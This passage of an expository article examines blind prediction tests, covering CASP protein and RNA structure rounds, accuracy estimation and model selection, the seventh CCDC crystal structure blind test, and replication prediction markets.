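The RNA claims could have been made in good faith. Scientists have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and many of the known ones resemble each other. A developer who tests a program on known structures may therefore be using ones similar to its training examples. That would fit CASP's finding that classical and deep learning methods both do badly when no related structure is available. A careful developer can remove similar structures from a retrospective test but, unlike in a blind round, has to decide how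 similar is too similar, and a lenient choice raises the score.

CASP15 provides stronger evidence about how groups compare than about how methods compare. It had only twelve targets, and the best classical entries came from experienced modellers who could use their own judgement. Deep learning lost to these modellers using their tools, but it might not have lost to the tools alone. CASP16 had over three times as many targets and produced similar results.

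Many groups still submit RNA models despite the poor results. For the 2026 round, CASP lists 103 groups that did so, slightly more than the 99 that submitted models of single proteins.

### Comparing one round with another

Comparing the GDT_TS figures directly may give a misleading picture of progress. The 2022 figure below comes from CASP's table for that round.

| Round | What the figure describes | GDT_TS |
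|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | Best models of proteins without a template, average | 52.9 |
| CASP13 (2018) | Best models of proteins without a template, average | 65.7 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold2 on all targets, median | 92.4 |
| CASP15 (2022) | Yang-Server on 108 domains, average | 83.9 |
| CASP16 (2024) | Yang-Server on 84 domains, average | 87.6 |

The groups in CASP15 could use AlphaFold2 itself, so the large drop in scores between 2020 and 2022 can't mean that prediction got much worse. Part of the drop comes from comparing a median for 2020 with an average for 2022, since a few very poor models lower an average but barely change a median. The targets were also different.

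The 3.7-point rise from CASP15 to CASP16 seems more reliable, because both figures are averages for the top-ranked entry. The share of domains on which that entry scored above 80 also rose, from 68% to 82%. But *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes the progress between the two rounds as "very subtle".

If scores on individual domains scatter by about 13 points around their average, the average scores of two equally hard rounds of 108 and 84 domains would typically differ by 13 × √(1/108 + 1/84), or about 1.9 points, because the proteins were different. The observed rise is about twice that, so chance alone is not a very good explanation. But the CASP16 proteins may have been slightly easier, in which case the score could have risen with little improvement in the methods.

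Results in small categories are much noisier. Only three of the 37 complexes in CASP15 were antibodies bound to their targets, so one more success would have raised a group's success rate on these by 33 percentage points. With 12 RNA targets, one more success raises the rate by about 8 points, and a group that gets half of them right has a 95% margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. These samples are too small to detect a modest improvement from one round to the next.

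The organisers of CASP17 chose targets that are hard for current programs, and larger samples would not remove the bias this creates. With targets chosen this way, average scores could stay level for years while the programs steadily improved on ordinary proteins.

The categories also change. *New prediction categories in CASP15* (Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues, 2023) describes four that were added in CASP15: RNA structures, proteins with small molecules bound to them, estimates of the accuracy of complexes, and sets of alternative shapes for one molecule. None has a long record to compare with. CASP15 also stopped assessing single proteins with and without templates separately, so the series that rose from 52.9 to 65.7 does not continue directly.

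CASP's rankings can't measure progress either, because they depend on how the other groups did. In the CASP12 procedure that Kryshtafovych describes, evaluators convert the score of each model of a target to a *Z-score*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that target. They then drop models two or more standard deviations below the average, recalculate, and set every remaining negative Z-score to zero so that groups aren't penalized too heavily for trying something new. If every model gained ten points of GDT_TS, the Z-scores would stay the same. Yang-Server's average GDT_TS rose from CASP15 to CASP16, but its average Z-score fell from 0.76 to 0.43, probably because its rivals had caught up.

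CASP ranks groups by adding up their Z-scores over all the domains, which rewards them for doing well on many targets. In CASP16, a group called FrederickFolding averaged 94.7, well above the winner, but came 94th because it had submitted models for only three domains.

Assessors can make rounds easier to compare by keeping the same scoring formula for at least two rounds. For example, Croll, Sammito and colleagues used the main score that assessors had developed for CASP12 to rank the CASP13 groups that predicted proteins with templates. CASP can also rescore old models. Its *TS Analysis* for the first nine rounds includes results that it recalculated in 2019 with newer comparison programs. Both methods apply the same measure to old and new models, but they can't make the old and new targets equally hard.

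CASP sorts domains into easy, medium and hard so that readers can compare results on domains of similar difficulty. In earlier rounds, these classes depended largely on whether a template was available. The categories are broad, however, and each contains only part of an already small set of targets.

A better check is to run the same program in both rounds. If an unchanged program gains three points, the targets have probably become easier by about that much, and only gains beyond that are progress. ColabFold, a widely used way of running AlphaFold2, can serve as the unchanged program. A baseline version averaged 84.0 on the 69 CASP16 domains it predicted, and the assessors found that more groups beat ColabFold in CASP16 than in CASP15. This is better evidence of progress than the 3.7-point rise, since ColabFold was compared with other groups on the same targets in each round. ColabFold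 is still not a perfectly fixed standard, because it searches databases of related sequences and may do better on the same protein as these grow.

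## Can a structure prediction be judged before the experiment is published?

Every score described so far requires the experimental structure. Biologists who use a prediction usually don't have that structure, so they need another way to judge the prediction's accuracy. Since 2006, CASP has run a category called accuracy estimation, in which groups rate models while the experimental structure is still secret. This is the part of CASP closest to supervision, because the judge must assess an answer without knowing the correct one. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the 2020 round tested over 70 accuracy estimation methods.

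### What the judges do

The organisers release the submitted models to the judges after the deadline for structures has passed. Under CASP's 2026 rules, judges have two days to return their estimates.

*Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes the task in the 2024 round. Judges gave each model of a protein complex two scores, one for how closely its overall shape would match the experiment and one for its interfaces, the surfaces where chains touch. They could also rate each interface residue separately. The 41 complexes had 13,640 models in total, with about 5.6 million interface residues, so programs have to do the rating.

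When the experimental structures are available, the assessors calculate the true scores and compare them with the estimates using correlation, AUC and *loss*. Loss is the true score of the best available model minus the true score of the model that the judge rated highest. Suppose three models have true scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, and a judge rates them 0.80, 0.88 and 0.30. The correlation is 0.98, but the judge rated the second-best model highest, for a loss of 0.05. A judge can get a high correlation just by recognising bad models, so loss matters more to a biologist who wants a single good one.

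The assessors left out the few complexes for which nobody had built a reasonable model, because loss means little when there is no good model to pick. They also calculated all these measures separately for each complex, so a judge got no credit for warning that every model of a complex was poor.

### The strength of a simple consensus

One of the best ways to rate a model is to measure how much it resembles all the others, because correct models must resemble each other, while wrong ones can be wrong in different ways. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reproduces the official results for 2022, in which this simple consensus came second among 22 entries for overall shape. Its ratings correlated at 0.64 with a version of GDT_TS, slightly above the 0.63 of the winner, MULTICOM_qa. The winner did better on the TM-score, at 0.71 against 0.64. Both had AUCs of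 about 0.7, well above guessing but far from reliable.

In CASP16, only a few judges beat the consensus, and all of them used some form of it. Consensus can mislead if most groups run the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, because the wrong models will agree. It also can't help a biologist who has only one model and no others to compare it with.

Fadini and colleagues therefore want CASP to identify judges that rely on consensus. They suggest releasing a few models first and the full set later, as CASP did in earlier rounds. *Machine Learning Approaches for Quality Assessment of Protein Structures* describes the old procedure, in which judges rated 20 models of widely varying quality and then 150 of similarly high quality. If a model's rating changes when other models are added, the judge is probably using consensus.

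Ratings of individual interface residues improved more clearly between the two rounds. The table gives average correlations with the true values for three leading groups in each round.

| What the rating should match | CASP15 | CASP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to nearby atoms (LDDT) | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Contact areas (CAD) | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Local interface quality (PatchDockQ) | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Local interface quality (PatchQS) | 0.41 | 0.75 |

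The assessors changed the definition of LDDT in CASP16, and under the old definition the correlation was 0.67. The targets also changed, so some of the gain could come from complexes that were easier to judge.

### Builders' estimates and outside estimates

Builders also estimate the accuracy of their own models. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a pLDDT score, its prediction of the LDDT score that part will get. CASP requires such an estimate with every protein model and checks how far it is from the true value.

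In CASP16, AlphaFold's own estimates of model quality were better than those of independent methods on single proteins. Kryshtafovych compares them on 24 proteins for which there were thousands of AlphaFold2 models to choose from. Picking the model with the best self-estimate gave a median loss of about 0.02 on the LDDT scale, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods.

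Fadini and colleagues also compared accuracy estimates for 130 complexes modelled by the AlphaFold3 server, five for each of 26 targets. The server's pLDDT values for interface residues were about as accurate as the best outside judges' estimates. They were less accurate on contacts between chains, which pLDDT is not designed to measure.

AlphaFold has an advantage in judging its own predictions because its confidence score, pLDDT, comes from the same process that built the structure, whereas an outside judge usually starts from the finished structure. DeepMind also optimised pLDDT to match the true LDDT score. CASP compares stated confidence values with the true ones, so an overconfident estimate would count against the group that submitted it.

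For 2026, CASP called builders' estimates "consistently reliable" and stopped asking outside judges to rate single proteins. This is reasonable if outside judges have little to add, but most of the evidence is about AlphaFold. In CASP16, the best self-estimates all came from 25 groups that mainly gave a separate value for each atom, and the top groups told the assessors they had used AlphaFold3. One group, PLMfold, seemed to improve on AlphaFold3's estimates, but its advantage disappeared when the assessors removed three of the 93 domains. Fadini and colleagues found little sign that groups had changed AlphaFold's confidence values. The results therefore don't show that builders in general can judge their own work.

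Self-estimates are useful as well as accurate, because experimenters can give less weight to the uncertain parts of a model when they fit it to their measurements. Weighting the AlphaFold3 server's models this way raised their average score for usefulness in solving a structure from 13.0 to 17.6.

Builders are worse at choosing among their own models. A group that numbered its five models at random would label its best one "model 1" 20% of the time. For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that many leading groups did only slightly better than that. The most successful, PEZYFoldings, put its best model first for 30 of 74 domains, or 41%. For complexes, it did so about 60% of the time, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. These figures overstate the problem when the five models are nearly identical, because picking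 the second best then sacrifices almost no accuracy.

Losses are larger for complexes. Kryshtafovych reports that the simple consensus had a median loss of about 0.1 on the QS-score, which measures interface contacts on a scale from 0 to 1. The best participating judge, ModFOLDdock2, did slightly worse. For most complexes at least one judge picked a model close to the best, but no judge did so consistently, and a biologist would not know in advance which one to rely on.

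CASP17 still had outside groups estimate the accuracy of interfaces in models of protein complexes. It also began asking builders to rate their own models of RNA and DNA, and of proteins with small molecules bound to them. Mao and Yang report that the Nankai and Tianjin team ranked first in accuracy estimation on three sets of models. They again give only ranks, so it isn't clear whether accuracy estimation has improved since 2024.

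### What human experts add

Kryshtafovych writes that methods with human input did better than servers, which have less time, for much of CASP's history. But in CASP16, Yang-Server ranked first on single proteins by GDT_TS, above every method with human input. It also had the highest score for contacts between the chains of protein complexes.

The human groups do better on other measures. The assessors of complexes, who combined several scores, put groups from two other laboratories at the top. People also still help on particular targets, such as a CASP16 protein from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold3 and ColabFold tended to predict a bent shape, but viral tail proteins of this kind are usually long and straight. A team called MULTICOM first submitted a bent model. With more time, it modelled the protein as three overlapping segments, each of which came out straight,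 and joined them. The assessors call this the most extreme case of human improvement over automatic predictions.

The team used its knowledge of the protein to reject a model the programs favoured. Such knowledge is most useful when automatic methods all make the same mistake, which is also when a consensus of their models is most misleading.

### Choosing among thousands of models

AlphaFold can produce different structures from the same sequence, and some may be much better than others, so the MassiveFold sets contain many models of each protein complex. Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025), in *MassiveFold Data for CASP16-CAPRI*, describe running AlphaFold on each complex with eight settings, which differed, for example, in whether it could use known structures as templates and whether parts of the network were randomly switched off. For each setting, they ran 15 versions of the network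 67 times each, which gave 8 × 15 × 67 = 8,040 models per complex.

On single proteins, over 60% of 28 leading groups improved after they received this pool, usually only slightly. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, because the AlphaFold3 server allowed only 20 jobs a day per account and the added stage let groups run more of them. Kryshtafovych concludes that the pool did not generally improve agreement with experiment, though it helped some of the less successful groups.

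The pool was more valuable than these results suggest. Raouraoua and colleagues studied 65 interfaces in 31 complexes and sorted them by how well MassiveFold had done:

| Class | Interfaces | What the pool contained |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41 | Good models, most of them close to the best |
| Hard | 17 | Usually a few models much better than the rest |
| Extreme | 7 | An acceptable model in only one case |

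For the hard interfaces, the pool contained more models of high or medium quality than any group submitted, so someone who could always recognise the best model would have beaten every participant. Selecting the five models with the highest AlphaFold confidence scores found some of the good ones but missed others. This selection still did better than a perfect choice from the 25 models of an ordinary AlphaFold2 run. For the easy interfaces, a careful choice from the ordinary 25 would have been better than relying on AlphaFold's confidence scores across the whole pool.

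The classes somewhat exaggerate the role of selection, since an interface could count as hard because its best models were far better than the rest. But the judges in CASP16 had the same difficulty when they had to choose five models from the pool. For each target, Fadini and colleagues took the most successful selection by any judge and checked where that model ranked. The average rank was 62nd for interface quality and 147th for overall shape. Both are within the top 2% of a full pool, but they assume that someone knew which judge to follow for each target. A few targets with many near-identical models also made the averages look worse. For ten targets on each measure, at least one judge found the best model.

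For complexes made of different proteins, AlphaFold's own confidence scores did better than all the outside judges. But SHORTLE, the judge with the most consistent results across all target types, used no deep learning. It compared statistical features of each model with those of 6,000 accurately determined structures. An independent method can therefore compete with judges built on AlphaFold.

A judge that works well on a small set of models can work poorly on a large one. Suppose one model in a thousand is good, so a pool of 8,000 contains eight. A judge with an AUC of 0.9 rates a good model above a bad one nine times out of ten, far better than the leading judges did in CASP15. But on average it will still rate about 800 of the 7,992 bad models above any given good one, so a group that can submit only five models could easily miss all eight. In a pool of 25 with one good model, the same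 judge would rate an average of only 2.4 bad models above the good one, which would usually make the top five.

When a large pool of candidates already contains good answers, generating more helps only as far as the judge can recognise the good ones. A better judge can't help when the pool contains no good answers, as with most of the extreme interfaces. Better candidates did bring progress on CASP16's eight antibody targets. The group kozakovvajda succeeded on over 60% of them, well ahead of the other groups, by using a traditional docking program to generate many ways of fitting the molecules together. Eight targets are too few to show that the approach will keep working.

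### From confidence to probability

AlphaFold reports its confidence in an interface as ipTM, an estimate of a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. An ipTM of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the interface is right, because that chance depends on how accurate a prediction has to be to count as right. Of ten predictions with an ipTM of 0.8, perhaps nine would be acceptable and only three highly accurate.

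Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert ipTM into the probability that a model meets each standard of accuracy. They use models of known quality to fit a curve from confidence to success rate that never falls. They tested the method on antibodies bound to their targets, fitting the curve to older structures and checking it on 1,257 newer ones. The raw scores ranked models well but overestimated how many would succeed, especially at the strictest standard. The corrected probabilities closely matched the actual success rates.

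The correction did not transfer well. The researchers fitted a curve to general protein complexes and applied it to 304 complexes from another collection, where it was less accurate than raw ipTM at two of the three standards. About 30 complexes with known structures from the new collection were enough to improve calibration at those two standards, and fewer were needed at the strictest one. A biologist working on a new kind of complex would therefore need some experimentally determined structures before trusting the probabilities.

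Calibration also doesn't help with choosing a model, because the curve keeps the models in the same order, apart from ties. It does let a biologist tell whether the top-ranked model is worth testing in the laboratory.

### Coding agents judging their own attempts

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether 12 coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, could predict the structures of CASP16 targets without using other neural networks. The test was retrospective, since CASP16 had ended two years earlier. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 without them. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold3 on proteins that had close templates. On proteins for which a search found no template, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold3's score.

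The agents could get feedback on their attempts from Rosetta, a long-established modelling package, and from a traditional force field, a set of equations for the energy of a structure. Zheng and colleagues found that this feedback favoured the better of two attempts by the same agent in one session barely more often than chance. The ban on other neural networks also kept the agents from using AlphaFold's confidence scores, which had been the best guide to single proteins in CASP16.

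## How do the crystal structure blind tests work, and what did they find?

Chemists who predict how small molecules crystallise, like protein modellers, must generate candidate structures and then recognise the right one. In the seventh CCDC blind test (2020–2022), the organisers tested these two tasks separately.

Participants get a diagram of which atoms bond to which and have to work out the molecule's shape, the size of the crystal's repeating unit, and how the molecules sit inside it. Most programs list plausible shapes for the molecule, pack them together in many ways, and estimate the energy of each packing. The packing with the lowest energy should be the most stable crystal.

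One compound can form different crystals, called *polymorphs*, which can differ in properties that matter for a drug, such as how well they dissolve. The energies of two polymorphs usually differ by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), and almost always by less than 8, according to *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues, 2024). The most trusted way to calculate these energies is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method with a typical error of about 3 kJ/mol. If two forms differ by 1.5 kJ/mol and the errors in the calculated gap follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 kJ/mol, the calculation will put them in the right order only about 69% of the time. A real search has to compare hundreds of candidates.

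### From three guesses to 1,500

In the first five tests, groups could submit only three structures per compound, so a group whose program generated the right structure but ranked it fourth got the same result as a group that never found it. With so few guesses, some participants in the second test also used "chemical intuition" to make their final choice.

In the early tests, groups did well on small, rigid molecules and badly on flexible ones. No group predicted the structure of the flexible molecule in the 2001 test, and groups had little more success with the one in the third test. In the fourth, which began in 2007, Marcus Neumann, Frank Leusen and John Kendrick used DFT and predicted all four structures correctly with their first guess for each. The fifth test included a molecule about as large and flexible as a modern drug, and large pharmaceutical companies adopted the methods because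 of the results.

By the sixth test, groups could submit 100 structures per compound. CCDC announced that at least one method had generated structures for all five test systems. The five systems were compounds, some with several polymorphs, and every group missed one polymorph of a former drug candidate. Other researchers later found two correct predictions that the organisers had overlooked because of the settings in their comparison software.

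### How the seventh test ran

The seventh test had two phases and drew 28 groups, with 150 researchers in 14 countries. Each phase had 22 groups, and 16 groups took part in both. The first phase, covered in a companion paper with the same main title by Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, began on 27 October 2020, when the organisers sent out diagrams of seven compounds. Groups had a year to return up to 1,500 structures for each compound. In the second phase, from December 2021 to June 2022, the organisers supplied lists of candidate structures for five of the compounds and asked groups to rank them.

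To get advice on how hard the targets should be without revealing them, the organisers showed experienced participants diagrams of other molecules and asked which looked difficult. They then looked for unpublished structures of a similar kind. They also withheld some facts that they had given out in earlier tests. For example, participants had always known the proportions of the ingredients in a mixed crystal, but in the seventh test they had to predict them (Arhangelskis 2024, *The seventh blind test highlights exciting developments in crystal structure prediction*).

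One compound's structure, that of a copper complex, did not stay secret because an unconnected group published it during the first phase. The organisers told all the participants, still accepted predictions and reported that the test for this compound was no longer blind. One successful group had used the published shape of the molecule because its method routinely draws on CCDC's database. For another compound, a mixed crystal with a pending patent application, the organisers moved the deadline forward to June 2021.

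One target was a molecule for use in electronics, and the database also held a close relative of it. The relative had bromine where the target had iodine, and its molecules packed in nearly the same way. Three groups said they had used the database for this target, and two of them found the right structure. Looking up a relative was legitimate, as it is with protein templates, but it made the target easier to predict than one would expect of a secret structure.

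CCDC was slightly less strict than CASP about keeping competitors out of the assessment. Two members of competing groups helped analyse the results and write the first paper, but only after all participants had seen the results.

### What counts as a match

A predicted crystal never agrees exactly with the measured one, partly because crystals expand when they warm up and most predictions ignore temperature. In the first phase, the organisers compared structures in three steps:

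1. They calculated the X-ray pattern that a powder of each crystal would produce, and rejected the prediction if the two patterns were less than 70% similar.
2. They took a cluster of 30 molecules from each crystal and laid one over the other, ignoring hydrogen atoms and allowing distances to differ by 35% and angles by 35 degrees.
3. If all 30 molecules overlapped and the atoms were less than 1 ångström apart on average (a root mean square), they checked the match by eye.

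A group succeeded if any structure on its list matched, regardless of that structure's rank. For the ranking phase, the organisers tightened the tolerances to 25% and 25 degrees because groups were now using more accurate methods.

These choices can change the result. One compound, methyl 2-aminobenzoate, crystallises in layers, and a candidate may have the right layers in the wrong order. Nine groups seemed to have found the structure when the organisers compared clusters of 20 molecules, but only two did with clusters of 30, and only one with clusters of 70 or more. For the electronics molecule, a limit in the organisers' software at first hid most of the correct predictions. After they fixed it, six groups had a match.

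### Which structures the groups found

The table gives the results of the first phase. Letters stand for the polymorphs that chemists had observed.

| Compound | Groups that tried | Groups that generated each form |
|---|---|---|
| XXVII, molecule for electronics | 14 | A: 6 (8 if the bulky side groups are ignored) |
| XXVIII, copper complex (not blind) | 8 | A: 5 |
| XXIX, methyl 2-aminobenzoate, with powder data | 19 | A: 1 |
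| XXX, cocrystal | 13 | A: 2; B: 3 |
| XXXI, agrochemical | 17 | A: 10; B: 9; C: 0 |
| XXXII, drug candidate | 13 | A: 3 (one doubtful); B: 2 |
| XXXIII, salt of an antibiotic | 14 | A: 5; B: 4 |

Groups did best on the agrochemical, a small molecule with three rotatable bonds. Eight of the 17 groups found both Forms A and B. No group found Form C, which has channels that probably hold solvent. Participants had no information about solvents, and the organisers hadn't expected anyone to find it.

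The drug candidate has eleven rotatable bonds. Two groups clearly found both of its known structures, and no other group clearly found either. One of these structures, Form B, was especially hard to find because its repeating pattern contains two molecules in different surroundings, so a program has to place each one separately. Only seven of the 13 groups searched for structures of that kind.

The exercise with powder data imitated a common problem in industry, where chemists often have only a powder of tiny crystals and its X-ray pattern may be too blurred for them to work out the structure. The organisers calculated a pattern for methyl 2-aminobenzoate, added noise, broadened the peaks and supplied it as a picture. Neumann's team was the only one of 19 groups to identify the structure. XtalPi, a company that sells crystal structure prediction, submitted a nearly correct structure in which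 every sixth layer was upside down. Neumann's team had generated that version too, and its powder pattern differed from that of the correct structure, although they calculated an energy difference of less than 0.1 kJ/mol, which was hardly enough to tell the two apart.

The cocrystal combines cannabinol, a compound found in cannabis, with tetramethylpyrazine. The organisers told participants that two of three possible ratios (1:1, 2:1 and 1:2) occur. Seven of the 13 groups named the right pair, 1:1 and 2:1. This is limited evidence of skill, because if every group had guessed at random among the three possible pairs, seven or more would have been right about 10% of the time. Two of the seven had guessed from the number of hydrogen bonds each molecule can form. Generating the structures was harder, and only XtalPi and Neumann's team found both.

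The same two groups did best overall. Neumann's team generated a correct structure for all seven compounds, and XtalPi for all except methyl 2-aminobenzoate. Both used a lot of computing time. Participants used over 46 million processor-core hours in the first phase, equal to more than 5,000 years on a single core, and Neumann's team used 9.5 million of them. But Bouke van Eijck, a retired researcher working alone, found Form B of the agrochemical and the main packing of the electronics molecule using about 30,000 core hours for all his entries.

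### Predicting disorder

In a disordered crystal, part of the molecule sits in different positions in different copies. Programs normally generate perfectly regular crystals, and the organisers did not tell participants to expect disorder. Two groups still predicted it, and Hunnisett and colleagues call these the first true blind predictions of disorder.

Neumann's team recognised that two of its cocrystal candidates were really one disordered structure. The organisers already knew about this disorder, in which the end of a carbon chain takes one position in 89% of the molecules in the measured crystal and another in 11%.

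The other prediction came from Sarah Price's group at University College London, which simulated how the atoms in the electronics molecule move at room temperature. The group reported in its submission that the bulky side groups moved between positions. The only structure measured by then came from a crystal at 90 kelvin (about −183 °C) and showed no such disorder. The experimenters did not report disorder in the side groups at a higher temperature until after the deadline. Nobody running the test could have leaked this answer, because they did not know it.

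### Ranking the supplied candidates

For the second phase, the organisers compiled lists of 100 or 500 candidates from the first phase's structures, favouring those that several groups had found, and included the observed forms. They altered every structure, keeping each change below 3%, to prevent groups from recognising their own work. They also left out a minor variant of the drug candidate's Form A, because no group had generated it and building it by hand might have given a clue to the answer.

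Hunnisett and colleagues single out three groups whose rankings agreed best with experiment: Neumann's team, XtalPi, and a team led by Daniel Boese at the University of Graz. All three used DFT and corrected for temperature. The table shows where they ranked each observed form at room temperature.

| Observed form | List length | Boese | XtalPi | Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics molecule, A | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
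| Copper complex, A (not blind) | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agrochemical, A (main variant) | 100 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Agrochemical, B | 100 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Drug candidate, A | 500 | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| Drug candidate, B | 500 | 25 | 51 | 35 |
| Antibiotic salt, A | 500 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Antibiotic salt, B | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranks for the electronics molecule are those of the best candidate with the right main packing, because the software fault had led the organisers to leave the exact structure off the list.

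The clearest success was with the antibiotic salt. Seven groups using DFT ranked Form B first out of 500 structures, and no group using another kind of method did. Fourteen of 17 groups also correctly found Form B more stable than Form A.

Ranking the agrochemical's crystal forms was much harder than generating them. Experiments show that Form B is more stable than Form A at room temperature, but by the organisers' count only five of 20 groups ranked it higher. Most DFT calculations placed the two within 3 kJ/mol of each other, which is about the size of DFT's error, so whether a method got the order right is only weak evidence of how good it is. Correcting for temperature changed the order in Boese's results from wrong to right.

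Machine learning gave mixed results. A group led by Noa Marom and Olexandr Isayev used DFT calculations to train a separate neural network for each compound. The networks agreed with experiment in many cases and, once trained, ran orders of magnitude faster than DFT. Two other machine-learning methods were inconsistent. A general-purpose energy formula did poorly, as did a program that scored structures by geometry alone.

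### What a single score would have hidden

Artem Oganov's group tried all seven compounds in the first phase and generated none of the observed structures. A single test combining both phases would have made it look like one of the weakest entrants. But when the organisers supplied the candidates, the group ranked Form B of the antibiotic salt first out of 500 and the correct packing of the electronics molecule second out of 100, so it could recognise good structures that its own search had missed. That search used only 287,000 core hours, about 3% of what Neumann's team used, and a longer one might have helped more than a better energy calculation.

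The software company OpenEye had the opposite problem with the agrochemical. It generated Form B in the first phase, but in the second phase its method changed the supplied Form B into a different structure before ranking it. Three other groups had the same problem, and none of them used DFT for the whole crystal.

Six groups took part only in the ranking. Two of them, led by Gregory Beran and Michal Hušák, produced results that the organisers judged consistent with experiment after allowing for error. A combined test would have required these groups to build or borrow a search program first.

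Testing structure generation and ranking separately also shows where a whole field is weak. For the drug candidate, most groups never generated the known structures, so a better ranking method would not have helped them. For the agrochemical, about half the groups generated both main forms, and the remaining difficulty was ranking them.

The split had drawbacks. The organisers' small alterations strained some of the molecules, which mattered little to groups that recalculated the whole crystal with DFT but hurt methods that treat each molecule separately. Two overlapping groups assumed that the organisers had deformed the structures deliberately, so they changed the structures substantially before ranking them and got worse results. The short lists also favoured slow, accurate methods over fast ones, whereas a real search may have to sort through millions of candidates.

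### Forms that nobody has made yet

In 1998 the HIV drug ritonavir had to be taken off the market. According to CCDC's *7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test brings new challenges for computational chemists*, a second polymorph (crystal form) had suddenly appeared that dissolved less well, making the drug less effective. If a blind test had used ritonavir a few years earlier, a group that predicted the second form would have seemed wrong because no one had yet observed it.

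For every compound in these tests, organisers can check whether a group's list includes the observed structures. But a predicted structure that matches no experiment may be a mistake or a crystal that nobody has made yet. Organisers can therefore measure what share of the known forms a method finds, but not what share of its predictions are false.

The antibiotic salt shows that the result of a blind test can depend on when the experiments stop. The chemists' first crystallisation produced Form A. When they repeated it they got Form B, and they could never make Form A again. If they had stopped after the first attempt, Form A would have been the only known form, and the seven groups that ranked Form B first would have appeared to be wrong.

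Chemists reduce this risk by trying to crystallise a compound under many conditions. For the agrochemical, they ran over 400 crystallisations. Even so, Neumann and Jacco van de Streek estimated in 2018 that for 15% to 45% of drug compounds in late development, nobody has yet found the most stable form. Neumann's company sells predictions of such forms, so it benefits from a high estimate.

The drug candidate is the hardest case to interpret. No group placed either known form within 3 kJ/mol of its lowest-energy candidate, and the DFT groups agreed that the gap was more than 4 kJ/mol. Hunnisett and colleagues suggest that there may be a more stable, undiscovered form. Powder patterns point to six further polymorphs with unsolved structures, and most methods gave candidates resembling one of these a lower energy than Form B.

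However, the calculations may be wrong. When the experimenters stirred the forms together in liquid, so that the less stable ones would convert, Form B was the most stable of all the known solvent-free forms, including the six unsolved ones, from room temperature to 100 °C. If the low-energy candidates correspond to one of those six, the calculations ranked them wrongly, at least at these temperatures. The DFT groups also ranked Form A as more stable than Form B, contrary to the experimental evidence. Because these groups use closely related methods, their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

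The measured structures can also be wrong. During the test, the experimenters worked out a room-temperature structure for the drug candidate's Form B from powder data. No prediction matched it, and the organisers first recorded a failure by every group. Neumann's team then proposed a different structure based on one of its predictions. This structure fitted the powder data better, and it was later supported by nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, which are sensitive to the surroundings of individual atoms.

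## How do replication markets draw out predictions when few studies are rerun?

CASP and the crystal structure tests get their answers from laboratories that solve structures for their own reasons. Researchers rarely repeat published experiments, however, so people who want to score forecasts of replications usually have to arrange the replications themselves. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues report 26 replications that ran from January 2022 to October 2023 and averaged 1,018 participants each. Forecasts take far fewer resources, so organisers can collect them for many more studies than they can repeat. They then need rules that give people a reason to forecast honestly on studies that may never be rerun.

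### One study, from claim to payout

According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Robin Hanson was the first to suggest markets on scientific studies, in a paper that asked whether gambling could save science. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues later applied the idea to replications in psychology in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. More recently, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making, which students at the University of Hong Kong repeated for their courses and theses.

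The organisers first picked one key result from each study. They used the usual criterion for success, a p-value below 0.05. For eight studies, success depended on several tests, and the organisers stated in advance how many had to meet this criterion.

A share is a bet on this criterion, which differs slightly from a bet on the original claim. Organisers therefore tell traders the *power* of the replication, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose a trader thinks an effect is 70% likely to be real, and the replication has 90% power to detect it. If there is no effect, the replication will produce a significant result in the original direction 2.5% of the time. The trader should put the chance of success at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.025, or about 64%.

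The replication team uploaded its plan to the Open Science Framework, a public archive, and froze it with a timestamp, so it would be obvious if the team later changed its analysis to get a particular result. Traders could read the plan, the original article and a short summary.

Each trader received 10,000 points, worth $50, and had two weeks to bet for or against each study. The first round ran from 10 to 23 December 2019. Traders could change their positions freely, and the closing price was the forecast. The organisers settled the bets in 2020 and 2021 and paid the winnings in gift cards. Unbet points were worth nothing, so even someone who agreed with every price had a reason to bet.

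When choosing claims, Holzmeister and colleagues picked one experiment at random if several in an article met their criteria, so they could not favour one that looked especially weak or strong. They also sent every replication plan to the original authors for comment before posting it.

### Keeping results from traders

People who run the replications are not allowed to trade. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked everyone who signed up whether they belonged to the replication team or had inside information, and excluded one of the first 136 people for being on the team. This check relies on honest answers, and it can't stop a student from telling a friend how the data look.

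A better safeguard is to close the market before the replications start. Holzmeister and colleagues posted their plans in October 2021, closed trading on 22 November and began the replications in January. Unlike with many CASP targets, no results existed during trading, so nobody could know or leak them.

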